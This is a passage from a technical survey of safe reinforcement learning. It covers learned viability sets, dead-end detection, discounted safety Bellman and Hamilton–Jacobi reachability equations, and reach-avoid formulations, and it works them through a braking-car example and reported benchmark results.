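Castellano and colleagues' algorithm uses this idea to train a neural network. The network takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each action, with 1/2 as the dividing line between safe and unsafe. Its training data always include a fixed batch of state-action pairs that the designer already knows to be safe. These might come from states near a stable resting point or from runs of a trusted policy. After an initial fit to this batch, training repeats four steps:

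1. The agent runs several episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network classifies as safe, and stores every transition.
2. The algorithm applies the right-hand side of the equation to the stored transitions and adds those that come out unsafe to the training data.
3. The network trains until it classifies all the training data correctly.
4. The algorithm recomputes the unsafe examples using the updated network. If the network misclassifies any of the new set, it trains again. Otherwise the agent collects more episodes.

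The unsafe labels spread backward from crashes the agent has had, much as removals spread backward in the set recursion. Castellano and colleagues report that, in their experience, the safe batch helps prevent the network from collapsing into the "everything is unsafe" solution.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum that an agent has to keep from falling past the horizontal. The agent could apply five different torques, and the safe batch was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps, with ten episodes between training rounds, and the experiment used five random seeds. The comparison method was a real-valued critic trained with a discounted safety Bellman equation and γ = 0.9999. Under this critic, an action counts as safe when its value is above a chosen threshold.

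The binary critic led to fewer failures during training. Castellano and colleagues describe its rate of safe episodes after training as "perfect" in the text and "almost perfect" in the plot's caption. The discounted critic was completely safe only with high thresholds, which also left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The comparison after training is more informative because the two methods explored differently during training. The agent with the discounted critic followed an exploration schedule from earlier work, while the agent with the binary critic always chose at random among the actions it considered safe.

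The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so this is a small test. The theorem doesn't cover the trained network, because it applies to functions that satisfy the equation at every state, and the training loop checks the equation only on stored transitions. The agent also has to fail during training, since it learns what is unsafe only from crashes.

### Loops in the dead-end equation

The undiscounted equation for V_D has the same defect. Its false solution for the car is −1 at every non-crashed state. A parked car can stay parked forever without ever reaching an outcome that would correct the value.

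The dead-end papers make several assumptions about how episodes end, and not all of them exclude the false solution. In the exploration work, Fatemi and colleagues require every trajectory from a dead-end to reach failure in a finite, possibly random, number of steps. This excludes endless loops among dead-ends, but the false solution comes from loops among savable states. In the medical study, Fatemi and colleagues require at least one trajectory from every state to have some chance of ending. The car example meets this requirement, because a parked car can always accelerate into the wall, but still has the false solution.

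Their proof that −Q_D is a probability of death does exclude it, by assuming that every run under the best policy ends in either death or recovery. In any solution, the value of a state must be at least the average value of the states that the best action leads to. Following the best policy to the end of every run therefore shows that no solution can lie below the true value. The assumption is reasonable in intensive care, where every stay ends, but it fails for the car, whose best policy is to stop and stay stopped.

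When loops are possible, the result depends on the initial guess. If an algorithm is given the transition probabilities and starts with a value of 0 everywhere, then after k updates the value of a state is minus the lowest achievable probability of failing within k steps. This is the probabilistic version of the set recursion, and the values converge to V_D if there are finitely many states and actions. If the algorithm starts at −1, it may never leave the false solution.

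Fatemi and colleagues warn that starting at −1 can produce false positives, because every state-action pair missing from the data will look like a dead-end. In a system with loops, pairs that do appear in the data can also keep the wrong value. Their security rule caps the probability of each action at 1 + Q_D(s, a). If Q_D is −1 for every action, each must have probability 0, which no policy can satisfy.

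They also explain why finding dead-ends may be easier than finding the best policy. Whatever the agent does in a dead-end, the next state is either another dead-end or a failure. The values of dead-ends therefore depend only on one another and on the failures, so an algorithm can learn them accurately before it has worked out what to do elsewhere.

### Learning the rounds from recorded data

Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), runs the set recursion on a fixed collection of recorded transitions. The agent does not interact with the environment during training, so training requires no new failures. The method trains a separate classifier for each round and keeps the labels as yes or no, partly to avoid the decay that discounted safety values undergo over long horizons.

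In round k, each recorded transition from s to s′ gets the label 1 if it involved no safety violation and s′ was in the set from round k−1, and 0 otherwise. The exact recursion would keep s if any possible action got a 1, but the data contain only recorded actions, so the classifier estimates the probability that an action drawn from the data gets a 1 in s. The state stays in the set if this estimate is at least a threshold p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. For example, if 30% of recorded drivers in some state braked in time and the rest crashed, the state stays in the set.

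During training, a label of 1 counts 199 times as much as a label of 0, so that the classifier does not miss rare successes. This weighting inflates the classifier's output, so a true probability of 0.1 becomes about 0.96. The method then reverses the inflation and fits a small correction on held-out data, so that p_min applies to an ordinary probability.

A later round can remove a dead-end that the classifier wrongly keeps, but it can't restore a savable state that the classifier wrongly removes, because each round selects only from the previous set. A wrong removal can also lead to others. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes (1,1) from the car's safe set. The only way to survive from (2,2) is to brake into (1,1), so the next round removes (2,2). The two rounds after that remove (4,3) and then (7,4), although all three of these states are savable too.

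Removed states can't simply be allowed to return, because the convergence proof relies on the sets only getting smaller. Instead, Wang and Zhang reduce wrong removals by protecting states that the records show to be safe for long enough. If at least k violation-free transitions follow a recorded state, that state stays in the set in round k, whatever the classifier estimates. In a deterministic system, such a record proves that the agent can survive k steps from that state.

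This protection runs out as the rounds continue. A state recorded ten steps before the end of a safe trajectory loses it in round 11, even if the recording stopped only because time was up. From then on, the state's status depends on the classifier's estimate.

### What the data must contain

Wang and Zhang prove a recovery theorem for deterministic systems that also meet the earlier convergence conditions. Let C be a set of non-failed states such that, from every state in C, an action from the data has probability at least α of staying in C without a violation. Suppose the classifiers never underestimate the true probability by more than ε₋ or overestimate it by more than ε₊. If

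ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then after every round the learned set contains all of C and no state outside Kₖ. In the limit, it contains C and no dead-ends. If the whole viability kernel satisfies the condition on C, the method recovers the kernel exactly.

Suppose the car's recorded driver chose among the three actions at random. In every kernel state, at least one action keeps the car in the kernel, so α is 1/3. With p_min = 0.1, the method finds the whole kernel if the classifiers overestimate by less than 0.1 and underestimate by at most 0.23.

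Now suppose the driver braked only one time in twenty at (7,4). The car could have stopped from there, but the true probability is 0.05, so even a perfect classifier will remove the state once no recorded run from it is long enough to protect it. Lowering p_min would keep the state, but smaller overestimates would then be enough to misclassify dead-ends as safe. The learned set therefore tends to be too small when the data contain too few of the right actions.

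States missing from the data are more dangerous than missing actions. If no recorded driver was near (6,4), the classifier has to extrapolate from other parts of the state space, and its estimate can be wrong in either direction. The theorem requires accurate estimates at every state still in the set, including states the data do not cover. Held-out data from the same drivers cannot test the estimates at those uncovered states, because the drivers did not visit them.

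When the outcomes of actions can be random, an estimate of 0.1 could mean that one action in ten always works, or that every action works one time in ten. The first state is savable and the second is very dangerous, but the round-by-round classifiers do not distinguish them. MoViL therefore adds a later check on individual actions, with a much stricter threshold of 0.99. The recovery theorem does not extend to systems with random outcomes.

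The method stops when the share of held-out states that pass every round so far has almost stopped changing. In the exact recursion, a round without removals proves that the recursion is finished. An almost constant share on a sample is weaker evidence, because a few remaining dead-ends may be all that keeps many others in the set.

### Accuracy on a car that cannot stop

Wang and Zhang compared the learned region with a numerical solution for a *Dubins car*, a standard test model that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 200,000 transitions with random or full steering. Their starting points were spread over the space but concentrated near the obstacle. Wang and Zhang tested the classifiers on 60,000 states and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

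They also tested FISOR, which learned from the same data with discounted updates, and FVI, which used the car's known equations of motion and a different Bellman operator designed to combine discounting with an exact boundary. In the table, "overlap" is the number of states that both the method and the reference classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them classifies as safe.

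| Method | Overlap with the reference | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL had the best overlap, but it beat FVI by 0.27 percentage points, about the same as the standard deviation of MoViL's own results across the three seeds (0.25). It also had the highest rate of the dangerous error, twice that of FVI. FISOR made almost no dangerous errors but rejected more of the safe region. Which method is best depends on how much worse a missed dead-end is than a needless restriction.

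The test favors learning from records because the data cover the space well and include plenty of hard steering. Its horizon is also short. With the speed, turning limit and obstacle size that Wang and Zhang used, a car that heads straight for the obstacle's center and turns as hard as it can will hit the obstacle within about ten steps, if at all. The learned region therefore improved little after about ten rounds, and the runs ended after 20 or 23. The result does not show how errors would build up if dead-ends lay hundreds of steps from failure.

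### Seventeen tasks with recorded data

Wang and Zhang then used the learned sets to control agents in 17 simulated tasks. In eight of them, a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot moves along a corridor or around a circle. In the other nine, a car drives on roads of varying difficulty and traffic density.

The agent's ordinary policy imitates recorded trajectories with high reward and low safety cost. Before the agent acts, two networks estimate whether the proposed action will lead to a state in the learned set. If the lower of the two estimates is at least 0.99, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it considers ten candidates, the original action and nine random variations, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This action does not have to pass the safety check, so the agent sometimes acts without a certificate.

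Each task had a cost limit of 10. The table shows costs divided by this limit, so the highest acceptable value is 1. It includes four of the seven methods that Wang and Zhang compared. GSCO and LSPC are recent offline methods that build safety into the policy itself.

| Method | Average reward, robot tasks | Average cost, robot tasks | Average reward, driving tasks | Average cost, driving tasks | Tasks within the limit |
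|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 |

MoViL had the lowest average cost in both groups. GSCO also stayed within the limit on every task, but MoViL earned more reward on 14 of the 17 and less on two. On four driving tasks, LSPC stayed within the limit and earned more reward than MoViL, but it exceeded the limit on nearly half of all tasks.

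The costs are low but not zero. An average of 0.04 corresponds to 0.4 units of safety cost per episode, whereas a viability kernel is supposed to allow no violations. Each result comes from three random seeds with 20 test episodes per seed, which is too few to measure how often rare failures occur.

Wang and Zhang also tested the method with parts removed on the eight robot tasks. The imitation policy alone earned the highest reward, but its cost came close to the limit. An agent that always chose the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less and still had a higher cost than the full method. The safety check therefore improved on cost prediction alone.

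Removing the protection of recorded safe states lowered the reward and raised the cost. Wrong removals make the learned set smaller and the agent more cautious, but the cost probably rose because the check then rejected good actions more often and handed control to the fallback. The fallback's cost predictions assume that the agent will afterward behave like the recorded drivers, so it can misjudge what is safest for this agent. Raising p_min had a similar effect on the circling drone. The cost fell as p_min rose to 0.2, then increased at 0.3, while the reward kept falling.

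On three tasks, training the safety classifiers on a quarter of the data gave results similar to using all of it, though the imitation policy and the cost predictor still used the full data set. This suggests that the method can work with fewer examples, but the experiment does not test what happens when the data leave out a whole region, for instance because every recorded driver stayed well away from the states where braking comes too late.

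## The discounted safety Bellman equation

A classifier that answers yes or no gives the same label to (7,4) and (20,4), although a driver at (7,4) must brake at once and a driver at (20,4) has thirteen cells to spare. A real number can express the difference. The *reachability value* of a state is the lowest margin ℓ along the trajectory, under the policy that makes that lowest margin as high as possible:

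V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ].

If the car can stop, full braking is the best policy and the margin is lowest where the car comes to rest, so V(d, v) = d − v(v−1)/2 − 0.5. This gives 0.5 at (7,4) and 13.5 at (20,4). At each of the ten dead-ends, V is −0.5, the margin of a crashed car. The viability kernel is therefore the set of states where V is above zero. Higher thresholds on V correspond to larger distances that the car can keep from the wall forever. For example, V is at least 4.5 exactly where the car can always stay five or more cells away.

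The value satisfies a recursion much like the one for yes-or-no labels. The lowest margin on a trajectory is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now and the lowest margin from the next step onward. The agent's action cannot change the first number, and the best it can do about the second is to move to the next state with the highest V. Hence

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

*CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns safety filters that carry over from one robot body to another, starts from the same definition and recursion.

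If the dynamics are known, an algorithm can set V = ℓ everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After k updates, the value of each state is the highest minimum margin the agent can achieve over k steps. The value of (6,4) goes from 5.5 to 2.5, then 0.5, then −0.5. It turns negative on the third update, and the set recursion also removed this state in its third round.

### The same recursion in continuous time

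Control theorists usually describe a system by a differential equation, ds/dt = f(s, a). Over a short time Δt the state moves to s + f(s, a)Δt. With a deadline T, the recursion becomes

V(s, t) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s + f(s, a)Δt, t + Δt) }.

Subtracting V(s, t) from both sides leaves two differences, the smaller of which must be zero. Dividing the second one by Δt does not change its sign, and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality*:

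0 = min{ ℓ(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V · f(s, a) },

with V(s, T) = ℓ(s) at the deadline. Ganai and colleagues give the version with the opposite sign and an opposing disturbance. With positive values for safe states, the disturbance would add a minimum inside the maximum over actions.

The first expression, ℓ − V, is the amount by which the margin will fall below its present level. It is never negative, because the present moment counts as part of the trajectory. In the second expression, ∂V/∂t is the change in V due to the approaching deadline, and ∇V · f is the change due to the motion of the state. The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable.

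Since the smaller expression is zero, neither is negative and at least one is zero. If the worst moment lies ahead, V is below ℓ, so the second expression must be zero and V stays constant along the best trajectory. If the worst moment is now, V equals ℓ, and the second expression may be positive because the situation can improve.

A continuous version of the braking car shows both cases. Let x be the distance to the wall and v the speed toward it, with dx/dt = −v, dv/dt = a, a between −1 and 1, and ℓ = x. Without a deadline, ∂V/∂t = 0. A car approaching the wall needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so V = x − v²/2, and the kernel's boundary is the parabola x = v²/2. The gradient of V is (1, −v), so ∇V · f = −v − va, which reaches its maximum of zero under full braking, a = −1. If the car is reversing away from the wall, v is negative and V = ℓ = x, so ∇V · f = −v, which is positive.

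In other problems V can have kinks, where its slope jumps and ∇V does not exist. This can happen, for instance, at states where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, a generalized solution that identifies the correct function despite its kinks.

The standard numerical method stores V at every point of a grid and updates all the values at each time step. With 100 grid points per state variable and 8 bytes per value, the memory required grows as follows.

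| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 80 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
| 18 | 10³⁶ | 8 × 10²⁴ terabytes |

A coarser grid helps only a little, and it makes the boundary less precise. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and Ganai and colleagues put it at six. A drone needs twelve, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Researchers have handled more variables in systems with a convenient structure, such as those that split into smaller independent parts, but most robots lack such a structure.

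### False solutions without a discount

Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with samples and a neural network. The network starts from more or less arbitrary values, which is a problem because the undiscounted equation has many solutions.

Setting V to a constant c at every state solves the equation whenever c is no higher than the lowest value of ℓ. The maximum over actions is then c, and so is the smaller of ℓ(s) and c. In the car example, −0.5, −3 and −1,000 all work. Each of these solutions puts every state on the unsafe side, like the "everything is unsafe" solution of the yes-or-no equation. Because the equation has more than one solution, this update can't be a contraction either.

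Capping the true value produces other false solutions. If V solves the equation, so does min{V, c} for any number c. A cap of 2 leaves the boundary unchanged because it changes only values above 2, but a negative cap makes every value negative, so every state appears unsafe.

No false solution is higher than the true reachability value at any state. If W is any solution and an agent always moves to the next state with the highest W, then by the equation W never falls along the agent's path, and ℓ is at least W at every state it visits. The agent's margin therefore never drops below the W of its starting state, so the reachability value there is at least W. Because the reachability value is the largest solution, starting from V = ℓ works when an algorithm can update every state exactly. The values start too high and reach the largest solution first as they come down. Sampled updates to a network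 do not keep the values above that solution, so they can fall below it.

### A discount factor for margins

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the false solutions by mixing in the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

This is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*. We can show that its update is a contraction by applying it to two guesses, V and W, that differ by at most ε at every state.

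1. The best next values differ by at most ε. The action that is best according to V has a W-value at most ε lower, and the same holds with V and W exchanged.
2. Taking the smaller of each value and the same ℓ(s) cannot widen the gap.
3. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γε, and the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s) cancels because it is the same for both guesses.

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. A constant c no longer solves the equation unless ℓ(s) = c at every state, because it would have to satisfy c = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γc.

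*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, had already given a discounted problem whose numerical solution is the unique fixed point of a contraction. Its update multiplies the next state's value by γ without mixing in the present margin. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 equation has a tighter contraction, which makes learning faster. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), proves the contraction for a fixed policy with random next states and an adversary that reacts to the agent's action.

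Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. Shrinking any gap to a tenth of its size takes 22 updates at γ = 0.9, 230 at γ = 0.99 and 23,025 at γ = 0.9999.

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends at once and only the present margin counts; otherwise the future counts too. For a driver who brakes from (6,4) with γ = 0.9, the possibilities are:

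| Where the episode ends | Probability | Lowest margin up to then |
|---|---|---|
| (6,4) | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| (3,3) | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| (1,2) | 0.081 | 0.5 |
| In the wall | 0.729 | −0.5 |

The average is 0.451, which is also the equation's solution at (6,4). A 27% chance that the episode ends before the crash is enough to make this dead-end look safe, because the car starts with so much room.

This interpretation is exact only if the margin never rises before it falls. Suppose the margins on a trajectory are 1, then 3, then −1 forever, with γ = 0.6. The expected lowest margin is 0.28, but the equation gives 0.76. The equation averages the later margins before comparing them with the present margin, so the 3 partly offsets the −1. Its value is never below the expected lowest margin.

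### Learning it from single transitions

*Q-learning* estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterward. The safety version needs only a recorded transition from s to s′ and the margin at s:

1. Look up the highest estimate at the next state, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
2. Take the smaller of that number and ℓ(s).
3. Multiply the result by γ and add (1 − γ)ℓ(s). This gives the target y.
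4. Move Q(s, a) part of the way toward y, by replacing it with Q(s, a) + α(y − Q(s, a)), where α is the learning rate.

Ordinary Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The rest of the algorithm, including stored experience and neural networks, can stay the same. Hsu and colleagues use one network to choose the best next action and a slowly updated copy to score it, which makes the targets steadier.

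Suppose γ = 0.9 and the estimates for a crashed car are already −0.5. A transition from (1,2) into the wall gives the target 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.40. Once the estimate at (1,2) has settled at −0.40, braking from (3,3) gives 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, and braking from (6,4) then gives 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The effect of the crash propagates backward one transition at a time, and the clearance of each earlier state weakens it.

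If the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, keeps trying all the pairs, and lowers its learning rate suitably, the contraction guarantees that the estimates converge. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the values of others.

The best γ for training differs from the best γ for accuracy. Hsu and colleagues found that when they started at a high value such as 0.99, convergence was extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well, so they raise γ during training. One of their schedules starts at 0.8 and halves the gap between γ and 1 after every twentieth of the training run, giving 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, up to a maximum of 0.999999. The early stages spread rough information quickly, and the later ones correct it. With this schedule, the exact value of (6,4) would first turn negative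 in the third stage, at γ = 0.95.

Many algorithms also learn a policy network and estimate the value of that policy instead of the best one. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, replaces the maximum over actions with the action the policy would take. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the states with nonnegative values are those from which this policy stays safe. Rao and colleagues point out that this set lies inside the viability kernel but may be smaller. For example, if the policy always holds a car's current speed, the set contains only states where the car is parked. A poor policy makes the safe set too small and a discount makes it too large, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

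### From small tests to eighteen dimensions

Fisac and colleagues checked their formulation by comparing Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, these included a lunar lander and a jumping half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. Fisac and colleagues trained the policies with REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when good outcomes follow them, and used the reachability value as the critic.

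Comparisons with exact solutions test whether the method finds the right boundary, but exact solutions are available only for small or specially structured systems. A grid for the half-cheetah, which has 18 variables, would need 10³⁶ points. The half-cheetah experiment shows that the method can train a policy at that scale, but without an exact solution it can't show how many dead-ends the learned value misclassifies.

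The equation remains in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted reachability operator for road vehicles and proves that it is a contraction. Other papers question the discounting. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that Fisac and colleagues' method scales to higher dimensions, but calls the way it adds the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) says that some discounted formulations obtain a contraction by changing the original meaning of reachability.

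### Dead-ends with a positive value

The car example shows how the meaning changes. Write V_γ for the solution with discount factor γ. Working back from the wall under full braking gives

- V_γ(1,2) = 0.5 − γ,
- V_γ(3,3) = 2.5 − 2γ − γ²,
- V_γ(6,4) = 5.5 − 3γ − 2γ² − γ³.

At γ = 0.9 the last of these is about +0.45, so the equation wrongly classifies (6,4) as safe. At γ = 0.99 it is about −0.40, so the equation correctly classifies (6,4) as a dead-end. The sign changes near γ = 0.949. The same calculation for all ten dead-ends gives the value of γ above which the equation classifies each one correctly.

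| Dead-ends | Margin now | Steps to the crash under full braking | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| (2,3), (2,4) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.750 |
| (3,4) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.833 |
| (3,3) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.871 |
| (4,4) | 3.5 | 2 | 0.898 |
| (5,4) | 4.5 | 2 | 0.927 |
| (6,4) | 5.5 | 3 | 0.949 |

At γ = 0.9, the equation misses two dead-ends, (5,4) and (6,4). At γ = 0.8, it misses five, and the value of (6,4) is 1.31. A car parked one cell from the wall is safe but has a value of only 0.5, so no threshold on the value could classify both states correctly.

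All the errors are of this kind. The exact solution never rejects a savable state, whatever the value of γ. To prove this, put the true reachability value V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation. Since min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′)} equals V(s), the result is

(1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ V(s),

which is at least V(s), because ℓ(s) is at least V(s). The update also preserves order: higher values on the right produce higher values on the left. Repeating it from V can therefore only raise the values until they reach V_γ. Hence V_γ ≥ V everywhere, and a state with a positive reachability value also has a positive discounted value.

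The equation also never classifies a state that has already failed as safe, because V_γ cannot exceed ℓ. The only possible errors are dead-ends classified as safe. Raising γ puts more weight on a minimum that is never above ℓ, which lowers V_γ or leaves it unchanged at every state. The set of states classified as safe therefore shrinks toward the viability kernel from outside.

To see which dead-ends are hardest to detect, suppose the margin stays at c for N steps and the agent then fails for good with margin −m. The discounted value at the start is

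V_γ = c(1 − γᴺ) − mγᴺ.

This is positive when γᴺ < c/(c + m). The next table gives the smallest number of steps for which such a dead-end looks safe when m = 0.5.

| γ | Margin 0.5 before failure | Margin 10 before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 49 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 488 steps |

The dead-ends that are easiest to miss have plenty of clearance now and a failure several steps away, and an engineer would most want a warning about these. Even with γ = 0.9999, a failure 488 steps ahead can be missed, about ten seconds ahead for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second. Multiplying ℓ by a constant does not help, because only the ratio of c to m matters.

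With finitely many states, some γ below 1 is high enough to classify every dead-end correctly, but choosing it requires knowing how far the dead-ends are from failure. If the margin is bounded and that distance has no upper limit, as with the number that doubles at every step, no γ below 1 is high enough.

The bias can affect the policy as well as the boundary. Suppose an agent must choose between a narrow lane, where the margin is 0.5 forever, and a wide road, where it is 10 for twenty steps before an unavoidable crash with margin −0.5. At γ = 0.99 the road has a value of 1.41 and the lane 0.5, so the agent takes the road. At γ = 0.999 the road's value is −0.29, so the agent takes the lane. In the original car example, the best action is to brake even at γ = 0.9. The danger there comes from using the sign of V_γ to decide which other actions to allow. A driver at (10,4) could then hold speed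 and reach (6,4), where V_γ is positive.

Learning errors can hide the bias. FISOR learned with discounted updates, yet almost all its errors in Wang and Zhang's Dubins car test were rejections of safe states. An exact solution of the discounted equation could not have rejected any safe states, so these errors must come from something else, such as the limited set of recorded actions or the network's approximation. The test's short horizon also made it easy for a discounted method. Later work changes the equation so that discounting does not move the boundary.

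### Reaching a goal without failing first

A robot can often stay safe by doing nothing, but a delivery robot also has to reach its destination. Hsu and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent can reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. The states from which it can do so form the *reach-avoid set*.

The reach-avoid set can exclude states in the viability kernel, because the agent may be able to stay safe from them but not reach the target. It can also include states outside the kernel, if the agent can reach the target before the failure it cannot escape. Even a state from which the agent can reach the target and can also stay safe may not belong to the reach-avoid set, because the two may require different actions.

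Let h(s) be a target margin, positive inside the target set and negative outside it. For a given trajectory and arrival time, the score is the smaller of h at arrival and the lowest ℓ up to that time. The reach-avoid value is the highest score over all policies and arrival times. With signs changed so that positive means success, it satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ h(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }.

The inner maximum takes the better of arriving now and continuing. The outer minimum then caps the value at the current safety margin, so a later arrival cannot make up for a failure on the way.

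This equation lacks the contraction property too. Hsu and colleagues add the discount in the same spirit as before:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), h(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ h(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }.

If the episode ends immediately, its score is the smaller of the two current margins, min{ℓ, h}, so an agent that has not reached the target gets a negative score. Discounting now lowers values instead of raising them. The proof works like the earlier one. The true value is at least min{ℓ, h}, because the agent could count the present moment as its arrival. Applying the discounted update to the true value, once or repeatedly, therefore never raises it, so the discounted value is at most the true value. Every state with a positive discounted value is therefore in the reach-avoid set.

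For the car, let the target be a standstill and set h = 0.5 − v, so that h is positive only at speed 0. The reach-avoid set is then the same as the viability kernel, because the car can avoid the wall forever exactly when it can stop. For (7,4), the discounted value is

γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − 3.5,

which is −0.40 at γ = 0.9 and +0.40 at γ = 0.99. The sign changes near γ = 0.947. At γ = 0.9, then, the safety equation wrongly accepts the dead-end (6,4), and the reach-avoid equation wrongly rejects the savable state (7,4). A car that obeyed the second equation exactly would brake earlier than necessary, but it would not crash.

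Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid sets grow as γ rises and approach the true set as γ approaches 1. This convergence requires that the true set has an interior and that the value function is not flat anywhere along its zero level. In a test with a point moving through a field of obstacles, they computed the sets by Q-learning on a grid of 81 × 241 cells. The sets were close to the target at low γ, grew as γ rose, and always stayed inside the true set. The sets computed with a neural network were also usually too small, but they had some errors near the boundary.

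The errors were larger in harder problems. In the table below, a false success means the network's value predicts success but the learned policy fails, and a false failure is the reverse.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car that turns sharply | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car that turns less sharply | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
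| Two Dubins cars, attacker and defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The theorem rules out positive values outside the reach-avoid set, but only for the exact solution. A network's error can exceed the cautious bias and produce false successes, which were more common here than the harmless opposite error in every system. Because the experiment compares the prediction with the learned policy's own performance, a better policy may have succeeded from some of these states, but a robot following the learned policy would still fail. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as untrusted and simulate it before relying on it. This supervision removes false successes to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

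They also compared the reach-avoid objective with an ordinary sum of discounted costs, which rewarded the moving point for reaching the target and penalized it for hitting an obstacle. When the penalty was as large as the reward, the ordinary objective found a decent reach-avoid set, but its trajectories often passed close to obstacles. When the penalty was a tenth as large, it did worse and learned more slowly. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, agents trained on summed costs failed to get around them from the central region, while the reach-avoid policy was correct except near part of the boundary. The comparison is not entirely even, because the summed costs used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid objective γ = 0.9999.

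In the game between two cars, an attacker tries to reach a target without leaving the arena or being caught by a defender. The attacker may win only because the defender has learned to play badly, so Hsu and colleagues ran a further check. They kept the attacker's learned policy and tried 59,049 action sequences for the defender from each of a sample of starting states. In 33% of the sampled cases where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one sequence stopped it. Where the learned defender had won, the search failed to find a sequence that stopped the attacker in only 1.2% of cases. They attribute these failures to the search, which made the defender repeat each action for several steps and so excluded some of its better responses.

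## Discounting without moving the boundary

Discounting gives the safety equation a single solution, but it also lets clearance now make up for a crash later. That is why the dead-end (6,4) gets a value of +0.45 at γ = 0.9. The cause is easier to see with the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s) moved inside the minimum, which does not change the equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ maxₐ V(s′) }.

The second expression is a weighted average of the present margin and the best next value. If the present margin is large enough, the average is positive even when the best next value is negative.

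Any fixed number c can take the place of the present margin in that average:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), (1 − γ) c + γ maxₐ V(s′) }.

The update is still a contraction, but only c = 0 always preserves the sign of the future value. A positive c can make a negative future value positive, and a negative c can make the value of a safe future negative.

### Mixing in zero

With c = 0 the equation becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }.

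Its solution is the highest minimum of γᵗℓ(s_t) along the trajectory that any policy can achieve. The factor γᵗ is positive, so it can shrink a margin but can't change its sign. From (6,4), full braking delays the crash until the third step, which gives a value of 0.9³ × (−0.5) = −0.36. All ten dead-ends have negative values at every γ between 0 and 1.

Every viable state has a value of exactly 0. The agent can keep all its margins positive, but γᵗℓ(s_t) shrinks toward zero as t grows, so no policy can achieve a value above 0. The equation therefore gives the boundary but not the margin inside it, and the car has the same value whether it is parked one cell from the wall or twenty.

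If every failure has margin −m, a dead-end N steps from failure has the value −mγᴺ, so an engineer who knows m can work out N from the value. However, the value shrinks toward zero as N grows, as the next table shows for m = 0.5.

| Steps to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
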